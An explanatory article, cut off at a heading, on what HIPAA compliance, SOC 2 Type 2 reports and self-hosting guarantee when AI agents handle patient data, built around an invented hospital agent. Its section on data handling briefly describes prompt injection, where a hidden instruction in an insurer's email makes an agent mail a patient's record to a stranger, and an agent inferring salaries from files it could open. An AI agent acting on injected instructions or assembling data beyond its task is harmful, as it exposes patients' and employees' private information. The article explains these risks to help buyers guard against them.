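# HIPAA compliance, SOC 2 Type 2 audits and self-hosting: what they guarantee when AI agents handle health and financial data

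## What is an AI automation vendor, and what are its buyers shown?

An AI automation vendor sells software that uses a language model to do office work, such as sorting mail, looking up records, answering customers and updating accounts. Its buyers include hospitals, health insurers and banks, which hold legally protected data. In the United States, such a vendor usually offers them three assurances. It says it complies with HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, whose rules govern the privacy and security of health information. It says it has a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how a company's controls worked over a stated period. It also offers self-hosting, which lets the customer run the software on its own infrastructure.

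Vendors tend to list HIPAA compliance, SOC 2 Type 2 audits and self-hosting on one web page, often as a row of badges. The three have little in common, since HIPAA is a law, a SOC 2 Type 2 report gives an auditor's opinion, and self-hosting is a choice about where the software runs. How much each one covers depends on what the product does with the records it receives.

### From chatbot to agent

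A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and returns text. Each such exchange is a model call. A simple chatbot does little more than pass a person's question to the model and show the answer on the screen. The person then decides what to do next.

An AI agent produces an answer and then acts on it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It excludes simple chatbots because their models do not control the sequence of steps. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US federal standards institute, similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for taking actions. NIST confined its inquiry to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves.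 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, pointed out in its reply to NIST that the term "agent" still has no settled definition. Buyers can therefore learn little about what a product can reach from seeing the word on a brochure.

The scaffolding is ordinary software that runs in a loop. It sends the model a prompt containing the vendor's instructions, the case material and a list of tools, which are functions the software can run, such as "find patient" or "send email". The model returns either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and the values to run it with. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. According to OpenAI, the loop ends when the model returns an answer with no tool call or calls a tool reserved for the final output; an error or a cap on the number of turns can also end it. The model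 only produces text, and the software acts on it, for example by opening a database, so the software is a natural place to limit what the agent may do.

OpenAI separates data tools, which fetch information, from action tools, which change a record or send a message. In a hospital, a mistaken lookup shows a record to a system that didn't need it, while a mistaken action can bill the wrong person. OpenAI advises builders to rate each tool's risk by whether it can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

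A connector is the code that links a tool to another system by logging in to that system and translating requests and replies. Many vendors now build connectors on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic describes in *What is Model Context Protocol?* as an open standard for communication between language models and external systems. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found that 20 supported MCP. When an old system has no interface for other software, as is fairly common in hospitals, some agents work through its screens instead, clicking and typing as a person would.

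The last part is the log, or trace, which records each step of a run and is useful when something goes wrong. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), under the protocol's July 2026 release candidate, one trace can follow a tool call from the application where it began to the connector and the systems behind it. But such a log is also another copy of the data. Sentry's monitoring software collects agents' prompts, model responses, and the inputs and results of tool calls by default, according to the company's *Data Privacy* instructions. A developer has to switch off the collection to keep that content out of Sentry's systems.

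How closely people supervise these agents varies. Staufer and colleagues report that in business products, staff set the triggers and limits by hand, but once an event such as a new email starts the agent, it often runs from start to finish with nobody involved.

### An invented example: the hospital group

In this invented case, a US hospital group buys an agent that handles 10,000 cases a month. It reads referral letters and insurers' emails, looks up patient records, drafts replies and sets up payment plans.

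Suppose a family doctor's letter referring a patient for knee surgery starts an agent. The software puts the letter into a prompt, and the model returns a tool call to search the patient records by name and date of birth. The connector returns the record, and the second model call produces a search for emails from the patient's insurer. In one email, the insurer says it will pay only part of the cost. In the third call, the model drafts a reply to the doctor, which the software saves for a clerk to check and send. The fourth call produces an instruction to the billing system to spread the patient's share over twelve months, and that instruction takes effect immediately. The fifth call returns a closing note with no tool call, so the loop ends.

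At five model calls per case, the agent makes 50,000 calls a month. The software usually resends the accumulated text with each call, so the patient's name and diagnosis leave the hospital group repeatedly during a single case. If the agent got one case in a thousand wrong, its mistakes would affect ten of the 10,000 patients it handles each month.

### The parties that hold the record

The knee patient has dealt with a doctor, a hospital and an insurer. The record has travelled further.

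| Party | Role in the example | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The hospital group | The original letters, emails and records |
| Agent vendor | Sells the agent and runs its software | Prompts, tool results, drafts and logs |
| Cloud host | Rents servers to the agent vendor | Whatever the vendor stores or processes there |
| Model provider | Runs the language model | Every prompt and every answer |
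| Connected applications | Email, patient records, billing | Tool calls, and anything the agent writes |

The vendor and the model provider are usually different companies. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and that only the big AI laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose among providers, so which company receives the prompts can depend on a setting. That company's terms determine what it may do with them. Voiceflow, which sells a platform for building agents, warns that some providers and service tiers may keep the data for a time, log it to detect abuse or use it to improve models. Voiceflow has a product to sell, but its warning follows from how these systems work, because data sent through a platform is subject to the practices of each supplier that receives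 it.

The hospital group also can't tell from the provider's name how much patient data the provider holds. OpenAI manages the infrastructure that the agent runs on in its Agents API, but its Agents SDK leaves deployment, storage and approvals to the vendor's application. Two vendors that build on OpenAI could therefore leave quite different amounts of patient data with it. The data may also pass through smaller suppliers, such as a monitoring company.

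Responsibility, like the data, is spread across more than one party. Staufer and colleagues examined Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, and concluded that the platform and the customer jointly produce this type of agent. The platform cannot foresee every way customers will use it, and customers have no means of inspecting the model.

### What the security pages claim

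Zep's *Security & Compliance* uses the phrase "SOC 2 Type II Certified", and E2B's *Security and compliance* uses "SOC 2 Type II compliant". Zep sells a component that retrieves stored context for other companies' agents, and E2B rents out isolated environments where agents can run code. Both phrases refer to an accounting firm's opinion on controls that the company's management had described. "Certified" is a loose word for this, because the result is a report with a scope, a period and possibly a list of failures. Neither company sells the hospital group's agent, but a vendor that did might well use both, and Zep's and E2B's reports would cover their own controls, not the vendor's.

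The phrase "HIPAA compliant AI agent" is a vendor's own statement that it meets a legal duty, which applies whether or not the vendor advertises it. The phrase comes from *What is a HIPAA compliant AI agent?*, a page by Cheryl Chai, who leads product marketing at Delight.ai, a seller of customer service agents for healthcare. Chai writes that "no model name or vendor label establishes compliance on its own", because the contract, the data flows and the customer's own practices all count. Delight.ai also advertises a "HIPAA Type I report". Despite its name, this is an assessor's opinion, and Chai explains that it covers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date, not how they worked afterwards.

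A line such as "runs in your own cloud" describes a deployment option and is not evidence of an audit. Zep invites buyers to "choose where compute, data, and keys live", and adds that the trust boundary moves with the choice. The trust boundary is the line around the systems that one party is responsible for securing. If the hospital group runs the software itself, it has to secure more of those systems.

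Vendors display compliance badges publicly, but most of the documents behind them are not public. Zep gives its compliance reports to customers on its Enterprise plan. E2B signs business associate agreements (BAAs) only on Enterprise plans. A BAA is the contract HIPAA requires before a contractor may handle protected health information, which is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care. A hospital department that relies on the website and buys a cheaper plan may find that the plan doesn't include a BAA.

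### Why buyers ask for these papers

The most obvious reason is the HIPAA Privacy Rule. According to HHS, the federal health department, the rule lets a hospital pass protected health information to a business associate, a contractor that handles such data on its behalf, only if the hospital obtains written "satisfactory assurances" that the contractor will safeguard the information. HHS lists billing and claims processing among the activities that bring a contractor under the rule, so it covers the hypothetical agent's work on payment plans as well as on referral letters. The law firm Holland & Hart says the two sides must sign the business associate agreement (BAA) before the AI vendor gets access to the data. It also warns that the same model may come in a consumer version, typically without a BAA, and a business version with one.

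A large organisation's purchasing rules also normally require a new supplier to go through a vendor risk assessment, in which security and legal staff work through a set list of questions and documents. A vendor that cannot produce the documents may be rejected, however good its product. Pypestream's *Security & Compliance* lists what one seller of customer service automation provides. The company offers its SOC 2 report and a summary of its yearly penetration test (a hired attack on its own systems) under a confidentiality agreement, and templates for a BAA and a European-style data processing agreement on request. Anthropic told NIST that big companies and regulated sectors hold back from using agents for sensitive work until a vendor can offer guarantees about security and control over their data.

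Buyers also ask because they can't see the vendor's systems directly. The hospital group has no practical way to inspect the vendor's cloud account or code, so it relies on an outsider's report. Public information would not be an adequate substitute. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for all but 5 of the 30 agents, but of the 30, 25 had no internal safety results disclosed by their developers and 23 had no information on third-party testing. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2 and HIPAA among its credentials for Breeze and names the firm that carried out a penetration test, but gives neither the method nor the results.

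Those figures cover only documents that were public at the end of 2025, and vendors may show customers more in private. The index also leaves out products built for a single field, such as an agent made only for hospitals. Even so, compliance documents are easier to find than evidence of how an agent performs.

### Data handling and model behaviour

The gap matters because an agent can do harm without any breach of security. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that has no access to a company's personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent had permission to open every file it used. NIST says that a model nobody has tampered with may still behave in ways that threaten the confidentiality or integrity of data, and treats this as a separate risk from attacks and planted backdoors.

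In the hospital group, the agent might confuse two patients with the same name and put one on the other's payment plan. Strong encryption and a complete log would not prevent this. Conversely, the agent might handle all 10,000 cases correctly while a supplier three steps down the supply chain keeps the prompts for years. Some failures involve both agent error and data exposure, especially prompt injection, where text the agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Anthropic points out that a manipulated agent takes a bad action, rather than just giving a bad answer as a chatbot would. For example, if the agent can send email, a hidden instruction in an insurer's message could make it send a patient's record to a stranger.

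Suppliers make a similar distinction when they describe their own duties. Zep, on the same page as its SOC 2 claim, tells customers that their own application remains responsible for tool permissions and for authorising actions. A buyer therefore has two separate questions to ask about each assurance. The first is how the companies in the chain handle the data, including who receives it, who can read it and how long each company keeps it. The second is how the model behaves with the access the buyer has deliberately given it.

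## What does it mean for an AI vendor to be HIPAA compliant?

The company that sells the hospital group its agent is HIPAA compliant if it meets the legal duties of a business associate for as long as it holds patients' data. Those duties come from regulations that HHS wrote under the 1996 act, in Parts 160 and 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 160 sets out the main definitions and the enforcement procedure. Part 164 contains three rules. The Privacy Rule covers who may use or disclose protected health information (PHI) and why, the Security Rule covers how to safeguard electronic PHI, and the Breach Notification Rule covers who must be told about a breach.

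### Who has the duties

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists three kinds of covered entity: health plans, healthcare clearinghouses (which translate billing data between formats), and providers that send health information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. The hospital group bills insurers electronically, so it is a covered entity. A therapist who takes only cash and files no electronic claims may not be one.

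HIPAA applies to the agent vendor because of its work for the hospital group. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a business associate as someone outside the covered entity's workforce who creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on its behalf for a regulated function. The agent's work falls within those functions, so the vendor is a business associate from the first referral letter the agent handles. A missing BAA is a violation, but the vendor is still a business associate without one. If the vendor sells the same agent to a furniture shop, it has no HIPAA duties for that customer.

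A cloud company that stores encrypted PHI without the key is still a business associate, as ZwillGen's *HIPAA and the Cloud* (2016) reports. In 2016, HHS rejected some suppliers' argument that they fall outside the definition because they cannot read the data. Other suppliers cite the exception for conduits, such as the Postal Service, which only carry information. That exception covers only "transient" PHI, according to Password Protected's legal blog post *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016). A model provider has to process the prompt in readable form to answer it, so it looks much more like a business associate than a conduit, even if it deletes the text a second later.

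NIST's glossary entry *business associate* shows that the definition also covers subcontractors that handle PHI for a business associate. The contracts therefore form a chain. Under the regulation, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the agent vendor must obtain assurances from its own subcontractors, but the hospital group doesn't have to. Some of the hospital group's exchanges need no BAA, because HHS exempts disclosures for treatment, claims that a provider sends to an insurer, and ordinary payment processing by banks.

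| Relationship in the example | BAA needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group and agent vendor | Yes | The vendor handles PHI on the hospital's behalf |
| Agent vendor and cloud host | Yes | The host stores PHI, even if encrypted |
| Agent vendor and model provider | Yes | Prompts contain PHI |
| Agent vendor and monitoring company | Yes, if the logs contain PHI | The company stores the logs |
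| Hospital group and family doctor | No | The disclosure is for treatment |
| Hospital group and insurer | No | Each acts on its own behalf |
| Hospital group and the bank taking a card payment | No | The bank provides a normal banking service |

Each company's responsibility for the next one in the chain depends heavily on what it knows. Under the text in Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a vendor violates the rule if it knew of a pattern of serious violations by a subcontractor and took no reasonable steps to end it. The hospital group has a similar duty towards the vendor, but neither provision requires a company to look for violations.

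According to McDonald Hopkins' *Who is a HIPAA business associate?*, the hospital group can also be liable for what the vendor does when the vendor is its agent in the legal sense and acts within the scope of that role. Courts look mainly at how much the hospital group controls the vendor's work, so a group that directs the vendor's daily operations takes on more of this risk.

### What the BAA must contain

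HHS published a sample business associate agreement (BAA) in 2013 and lists ten terms that every BAA must have. Most of these terms leave something for the parties to decide.

| The BAA must | Still to negotiate |
|---|---|
| Set out the permitted uses and disclosures | How narrowly to describe them |
| Bar all others, unless the law requires them | Whether the vendor may use PHI for its own administration |
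| Require safeguards, including the Security Rule's | Which specific controls |
| Require reports of unpermitted uses and breaches | How fast, and who tells the patients |
| Help patients get copies, corrections and lists of disclosures | Who answers the patient, and by when |
| Apply the Privacy Rule to any hospital duty the vendor performs | Which duties it takes on |
| Open the vendor's practices and records to HHS | Whether the hospital may inspect them too |
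| Require return or destruction of PHI at the end, if feasible | Which of the two, and what is feasible |
| Put subcontractors under the same restrictions | Whether the hospital may approve them |
| Let the hospital terminate for a serious violation | Whether the vendor first gets time to fix it |

The first row deserves the most attention. HHS offers two ways to draft it, either as a list of specific purposes or as a reference to the service agreement, such as "as necessary to perform the services". The reference is convenient but gives little protection if the agreement describes an agent that "automates administrative work". A list that names referral letters, insurers' emails and payment plans would bar the vendor from using the same records in a marketing feature.

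HHS adds that its sample BAA may not be enough to create a binding contract under state law. The sample also omits commercial terms such as indemnities. Apart from any liability under the BAA, a vendor that is a business associate is directly liable to the government. It faces civil and sometimes criminal penalties for using PHI in ways that neither its contract nor the law allows, and civil penalties for failing to protect electronic PHI.

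### Limiting what the agent sees

Even when an agent handles PHI for a permitted purpose, the minimum necessary standard (eCFR, section 164.514(d)) requires a covered entity to limit the PHI it uses, requests or discloses to what the task needs. The entity must decide which staff need which categories of information, and it needs a specific justification for using or disclosing an entire medical record. Business associates must respect the same limit.

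Disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment are exempt, so the hospital can send the family doctor a full reply. The agent vendor isn't treating anyone, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover what the hospital sends it. In the knee case, the connector returned the patient's record after a search by name and date of birth. If that record included a psychiatric history from ten years earlier, the hospital group would struggle to justify giving it to a program that schedules monthly payments. The program could do that with just the balance, the insurer's decision and the patient's contact details.

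This standard is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software, because the model chooses its tool calls during the run and nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will request. The practical solution is to limit which fields each tool returns. The hospital group could have one "find patient" tool for referrals and a narrower one for billing. Instructing the model in the prompt to look only at relevant information is much weaker, because the model still receives the whole record.

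### Risk analysis, access and logs

According to eCFR's *Security standards*, the Security Rule requires covered entities and business associates to ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all the electronic PHI they handle, and to protect it against reasonably anticipated threats. An appendix marks the more detailed measures as either required or "addressable". CustomsMobile's copy of the appendix, *Appendix A to Subpart C of Part 164*, lists risk analysis, risk management and regular review of system activity as required.

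A risk analysis is a thorough written assessment of where electronic PHI is held and what could happen to it. The hospital group and the vendor must each do their own. For the agent, the analysis should cover not only the patient database but also the prompts, the tool results, the unsent drafts and the traces held by the monitoring company, which make up most of the new exposure. It should also cover prompt injection, because security researchers and AI companies have written about this attack for years and a vendor could hardly call it unanticipated. HIPAA applies to the model's behaviour to this extent, but it doesn't set a test the agent must pass or a maximum error rate.

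FindLaw's *Appendix A to Subpart C of Part 164* lists unique user identification and audit controls as required and encryption as addressable. A company must adopt an addressable measure if it is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. Otherwise, it must document why it isn't and use an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. Two vendors can therefore both comply even if only one encrypts its database.

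In the hospital group, unique identification means the agent should have its own account. If it borrows a clerk's login, the log will show the clerk opening thousands of records, and nobody will be able to tell the agent's activity from the clerk's later. Audit controls mean the systems must record activity in a form someone can examine. No one will read 50,000 model calls a month, so the reviewers need alerts for unusual patterns, such as the agent opening 40 patients' records while working on one case. The logs also contain PHI and need the same protection as other PHI.

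### When a mistake counts as a breach

If the agent sends the knee patient's record to the wrong doctor, that impermissible disclosure counts as a breach under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* unless the hospital or the vendor can show a low probability that the information was compromised. They must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data are, who received them, whether that person viewed them, and how far the risk has since been reduced. They have a good case if the recipient is a doctor who is also bound by HIPAA and confirms deleting the email unopened, but a bad one if the recipient is a stranger who doesn't reply.

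The rule has an exclusion for unintentional, good-faith access by a "workforce member or person acting under the authority of" the hospital or vendor, provided it leads to no further improper use. The exclusion would normally cover a clerk who opens the wrong chart and closes it. It is less clear whether it covers an AI agent that does the same, since the drafters had people in mind.

HIPAA's deadlines for reporting a breach are looser than many buyers expect. Suppose a vendor discovers on 1 March that its AI agent has sent 600 patients' records to an outsider. The vendor must tell the hospital group without unreasonable delay, and by 30 April at the latest, which is 60 days after the discovery. If the hospital group first learns of the breach that day, it has up to another 60 days, until 29 June, to tell the patients. But if the vendor is legally the hospital group's agent, the group is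 treated as knowing what the vendor knows. Both 60-day periods then start on 1 March, and the patients must be told by 30 April. Because these deadlines are so long, many hospitals negotiate a reporting deadline of a few days.

Because the breach affected 600 people, the hospital group must also notify HHS when it notifies the patients, and must tell the news media if more than 500 of them live in one state. For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, it keeps a log and reports to HHS within 60 days after the end of the year. If the agent made ten mistakes a month, our invented rate, and each one sent a record to the wrong person, there would be 120 such incidents a year, and each would need a risk assessment or a notice. If the agent put the payment plan on the wrong account without revealing anyone's information, the patient would have good reason to complain, but the Breach Notification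 Rule probably wouldn't apply.

### Training on patients' records

A vendor with access to 10,000 cases a month has an obvious interest in using them to improve its product. Under HHS guidance, a business associate may receive PHI only to help the covered entity carry out its functions, and may not use the data for its own purposes except as needed for its proper management and administration. Tuning a model that serves only the hospital group could count as part of the service, if the BAA permits it. Training a model that the vendor sells to everyone is hard to justify on that basis. The exception for management and administration seems meant for running a company, including its accounts and legal obligations, so using it to cover product improvement would be a stretch.

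Training a model on PHI also makes it harder to meet the duty to return or destroy PHI when the contract ends. The vendor can delete the training files, but removing what the model has learned from them is far more difficult. Whether the vendor has met its duty would then depend heavily on the words "if feasible" in the BAA.

A vendor can lawfully avoid these limits by de-identifying the data. D3Rx's *HIPAA De-Identification Standard (45 CFR 164.514(a)-(b))* explains that data that meet the standard are no longer PHI, so the Privacy Rule doesn't restrict their use. The vendor first needs permission to use PHI for this purpose, and HHS advises the parties to state in the BAA whether the vendor has it. That clause can determine whether the hospital group's letters end up in a training set. HHS also suggests that the parties agree on the de-identification method and on what may happen to the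 resulting data.

HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify data. Under Safe Harbor, the company removes 18 categories of identifier, including names, most geographic details below state level, dates more specific than a year, and record numbers. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with statistical expertise concludes that the risk of re-identification is very small and documents the reasoning. HIPAA gives no figure for "very small" (Compliancy Group, *What is HIPAA 164.514?*), so two experts may reasonably set different thresholds.

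Safe Harbor works fairly well on a spreadsheet, where the name has its own column, but it is harder to apply to referral letters. Software can strip the knee patient's name, address and date of birth and still leave a sentence about the mayor of a small town who fell at the opening of the new ice rink. If names are replaced with codes that allow later re-identification, the eCFR text says the codes must not be derived from information about the person, which rules out a code computed from the patient's name. A hospital group that allows de-identification should ask which route the vendor uses and how it handles free text.

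### No official certificate

No government body certifies vendors as HIPAA compliant. HHS's web page *Are we required to “certify” our organization’s compliance with the standards* explains that the Security Rule requires no certificate. The rule does require an organisation to evaluate periodically how far its security meets the standards, and the organisation can do this itself or hire someone else to do it. HHS does not endorse or recognise private certifications. A company that has one keeps all its legal obligations, and HHS can still find it in violation.

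A private "HIPAA report" can still be worth reading. It can serve as the required evaluation, and it means that someone outside the company has reviewed it. Its value depends on what the reviewer examined. A report on the vendor's office network and staff training is little evidence about an agent whose prompts pass through two other companies, and a single-date report like Delight.ai's gives no evidence about the months that followed. The hospital group should ask for the full report with its findings, since a badge doesn't show what was examined, when, or what the reviewer found.

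The report may also help the vendor if HHS later considers penalising it. A January 2021 law directs HHS to take into account whether a company had recognised security practices in place for the previous twelve months, and a dated outside assessment is useful evidence that it did.

### The stalled Security Rule proposal

The Security Rule in force in December 2026 is largely the one that HHS adopted in 2003, with changes in 2013. In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter version. It would make nearly all the addressable measures mandatory, including encryption, and would require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Business associates would also have to verify in writing every year, based on an expert's analysis, that they had the required technical safeguards. That last change may matter most to a buyer of agents, because a BAA contains a promise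 made on the day of signing, and the hospital group currently has no legal right to a yearly update.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), HHS has moved the target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the project as a long-term action. The law firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. That forecast deserves some caution, because in the same note the firm expected HHS to leave the deadline for patients' access requests out of its Privacy Rule amendments, and HHS included it four months later.

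The industry's main complaint is cost. *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from the EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health records, describes more than 4,700 public comments. Many criticized the government's estimate that a yearly compliance audit would take two hours. The association calculated that a single record-software developer would need more than 12,700 hours to comply with the whole proposal. These figures measure different things, and the association has an interest in the outcome, but two hours is implausibly short for an audit of a hospital's systems.

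Commenters also objected that the proposal made too little allowance for small organisations, and that its definition of relevant systems could cover an entire enterprise because one department handles PHI. Most new duties would apply 180 days after the rule took effect, but the EHR Association wants at least 18 months from publication for the hardest ones. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) adds that the proposal would require encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. That objection seems right, and HHS could easily address it, since its guidance on breaches already points to specific NIST publications.

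*Healthcare Cyberattacks Increasing and Having a Greater Impact on Patient Care* (Alder, 2026) reports research by the security company Proofpoint and the Ponemon Institute that found attacks on healthcare organisations are increasing, costing more to resolve and doing more harm to patient care. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, but HHS gave the same trend as a reason for the proposal, along with the modernisation of health IT and widespread misunderstanding of the existing duties. By the EHR Association's own account, most of the industry agreed that the rule needed updating, and there was broad support for mandatory encryption and multi-factor authentication. The disagreement is mostly about the pace of change, exceptions and paperwork. Until HHS decides, a hospital group that wants yearly written verification or encryption without exceptions has to require it in the contract.

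### What the November 2026 amendments change

HHS did finish a different set of changes, to the Privacy Rule. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, it published the amendments on 19 November 2026 and they take effect on 19 January 2027. Organisations have until July 2027 to comply. The amendments cover patients' access to records and the coordination of care. They change some deadlines for agent vendors but not the basic position, and the reported changes don't affect the limits on training or the Security Rule.

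The main change gives hospitals and insurers 15 calendar days, down from 30, to answer a patient's request for records, with one possible extension of 30 days. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, adds that the new definition of an electronic health record includes billing data and that there is extra time to revise qualifying BAAs. A BAA that gives the agent vendor 20 days to hand over records the patient is entitled to see will no longer fit the 15-day deadline.

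An agent that handles requests for medical records needs more attention. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, an investment newsletter, reports that hospitals may not use an identity check that impedes access when a less burdensome one is practicable. An agent that keeps rejecting blurry photographs of driving licences could put the hospital group in violation. The amendments do not exempt AI vendors from the definition of business associate, though Gayed notes that they do exempt telephone relay services for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

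### Enforcement

The Office for Civil Rights, the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA, takes action against business associates, and its most common finding is a missing risk analysis. In 2025 it settled with Comstar, an ambulance billing company, after a ransomware attack that affected 585,621 people. The office found that Comstar had not done an accurate and thorough risk analysis. Comstar paid $75,000, about 13 cents per person affected, and accepted two years of monitoring. The same year, the accounting firm BST & Co. paid $175,000 after an attack that exposed the data of about 170,000 people. The office found BST's risk analysis inadequate too.

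Hospitals have paid more for failures involving their suppliers. Password Protected describes a $2.7 million settlement with a covered entity that stored electronic PHI on a cloud server without a proper BAA. A department that pastes referral letters into an AI product on a plan without a BAA would be making much the same mistake.

For a large vendor, $75,000 is a minor expense, and the office usually investigates only after a breach or a complaint. The lack of a penalty is therefore weak evidence that a vendor complies. Private lawsuits can cost more. Alder (2026) reports in *OneTouchPoint Agrees to Multi-Million Dollar Data Breach Settlement* that a mailing and printing vendor settled a class action over a 2022 ransomware attack affecting more than 2.65 million people. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so these cases rest on other grounds, such as negligence.

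The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, including false claims of HIPAA compliance. The online therapy company BetterHelp displayed a HIPAA seal on its website, but the FTC alleged in a 2023 complaint that no government agency or other outside body had reviewed the company's practices for HIPAA compliance. The FTC also alleged that BetterHelp had shared users' email addresses and health questionnaire information with advertising platforms such as Facebook. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing.

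Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, paid $250,000 in 2016 after the FTC alleged that it had falsely advertised its encryption. According to the FTC, the company said its product had industry-standard encryption that would help dentists meet their HIPAA duties, but the product used a weaker method of scrambling data. The case was based on the advertising, so a vendor can face a similar one even if it never handles patient records. A hospital group should keep copies of a vendor's security page and sales emails, because they may show what the vendor promised.

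### Health data outside HIPAA

HIPAA applies to certain organisations and their contractors, but much health information is held by others. It usually doesn't cover a fitness tracker, a period-tracking app or a general chatbot that a patient signs up for, because the company works for the patient and not for a covered entity. If the knee patient uploaded the same referral letter to a consumer AI product for an explanation, HIPAA would not govern what that company did with it. HIPAA also doesn't cover employers' own personnel records, even when they contain sick notes.

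The November amendments will make it easier for patient records to cross this boundary. They define a "personal health application" as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages, according to Pennic. Patients will be able to have their electronic records sent to these apps for free. The app's privacy policy, state law and FTC rules then apply to the app's copy, and one of the FTC rules requires many health apps to report breaches. A vendor that sells one agent to hospitals and another to patients may therefore be a business associate only for the first, and a visitor who sees "HIPAA compliant" on its home page can't tell from that phrase which product it covers.

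## What does a SOC 2 Type 2 audit test?

A SOC 2 Type 2 audit tests whether the controls a service company chose for itself were suitably designed and worked throughout a stated period. A control is a rule or mechanism that reduces a risk, such as closing employees' accounts when they leave or having a second person review new code. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). No law requires the hospital group's agent vendor to have a SOC 2 report. The vendor commissions and pays for the audit and decides much of what it covers, so two vendors can display the same badge after quite different audits.

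### From description to opinion

The vendor's management first describes its system, including the service, the software and infrastructure behind it, the staff, the data and the procedures. AICPA (2025) publishes criteria for this description, and the auditor, an independent accounting firm, uses the same criteria to judge it. Management also lists its controls and signs an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls were suitably designed and worked. The auditor then gathers its own evidence and gives an opinion on each part of the assertion.

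Accountants call a SOC 2 audit an attestation. Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue the opinion, and the firm follows the AICPA's attestation standards, as Journal of Accountancy (2026) explains. Consultants and software companies often help a vendor prepare for the audit.

A vendor's controls are judged partly against its own promises. Many of the criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". According to AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), those objectives in a SOC 2 audit are the company's commitments to customers and the system requirements that follow from them and from relevant laws. If the agent vendor promises to delete prompts after 30 days, its controls have to achieve that, but without any promise about prompts, the auditor has no such commitment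 to test them against.

Auditors test a control in four ways: they ask staff about it, watch it in operation, inspect documents or settings, and carry it out again themselves. Asking is the weakest method on its own, because staff can be wrong about their own procedures. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) shows how auditors combine these methods. The company sells contract management software with an AI assistant, and one of its controls is an anonymous hotline for reporting misconduct. The auditor asked an engineer about the hotline, watched an employee call the number and read the employee handbook.

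### Type 1, Type 2 and similar documents

A Type 1 report, like the one Delight.ai advertises for HIPAA, covers only the design of controls on one date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), for example, covers controls on one of the AI research group's platforms "as of August 1, 2025". A Type 1 report is a reasonable first step for a young company whose controls have not been running for long.

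A Type 2 report covers a period of time, but the label doesn't specify its length. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026), from a company that sells materials-design software, covers twelve months. An earlier report on the same product, QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025), covers the three months to 26 February 2024. ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from a travel company, also covers three months. A short period gives the auditor fewer events to examine, and a control that runs once a year may not run during it. According to BDO's *Navigating Changes to the SOC 2 Guide*, the AICPA's 2022 guidance deals with periodic controls that operated before the period began, so a buyer should check the date of any yearly test.

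Several other documents have similar names or appear beside SOC 2 on security pages.

| Document | What it covers | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect customers' financial reporting | An auditor's report for customers and their financial auditors |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls on one date | A description and an opinion, without tests |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of controls over a period | A description, an opinion, and each test with its result |
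| SOC 3 | Operation of the same kinds of control | A shorter report for the public, without the tests |
| ISO 27001 | A company's system for managing information security risks | A certificate from a certification body |

SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports have different purposes. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a SOC 1 report helps the auditors of a customer's financial statements. The hospital group might also want a SOC 1 report, because the agent changes patients' payment plans, which affects how much money the group records as owed to it.

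The international standard ISO 27001 requires a company to identify its security risks and run a continuing programme to treat them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. The certificate states the scope of the certified system but doesn't list the auditor's tests and results, so a buyer can learn more from a Type 2 report.

A SOC 2 audit doesn't test HIPAA compliance either. The AICPA notes that accountants generally don't use the SOC 2 criteria to report on compliance with laws. A vendor can pay for an extended audit, called SOC 2+, that adds requirements from another framework. Springs Hosting's *Type 2 SOC 2 with HIPAA/HITECH* (2025) is one example. HITECH is a 2009 law that strengthened HIPAA.

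### The five categories

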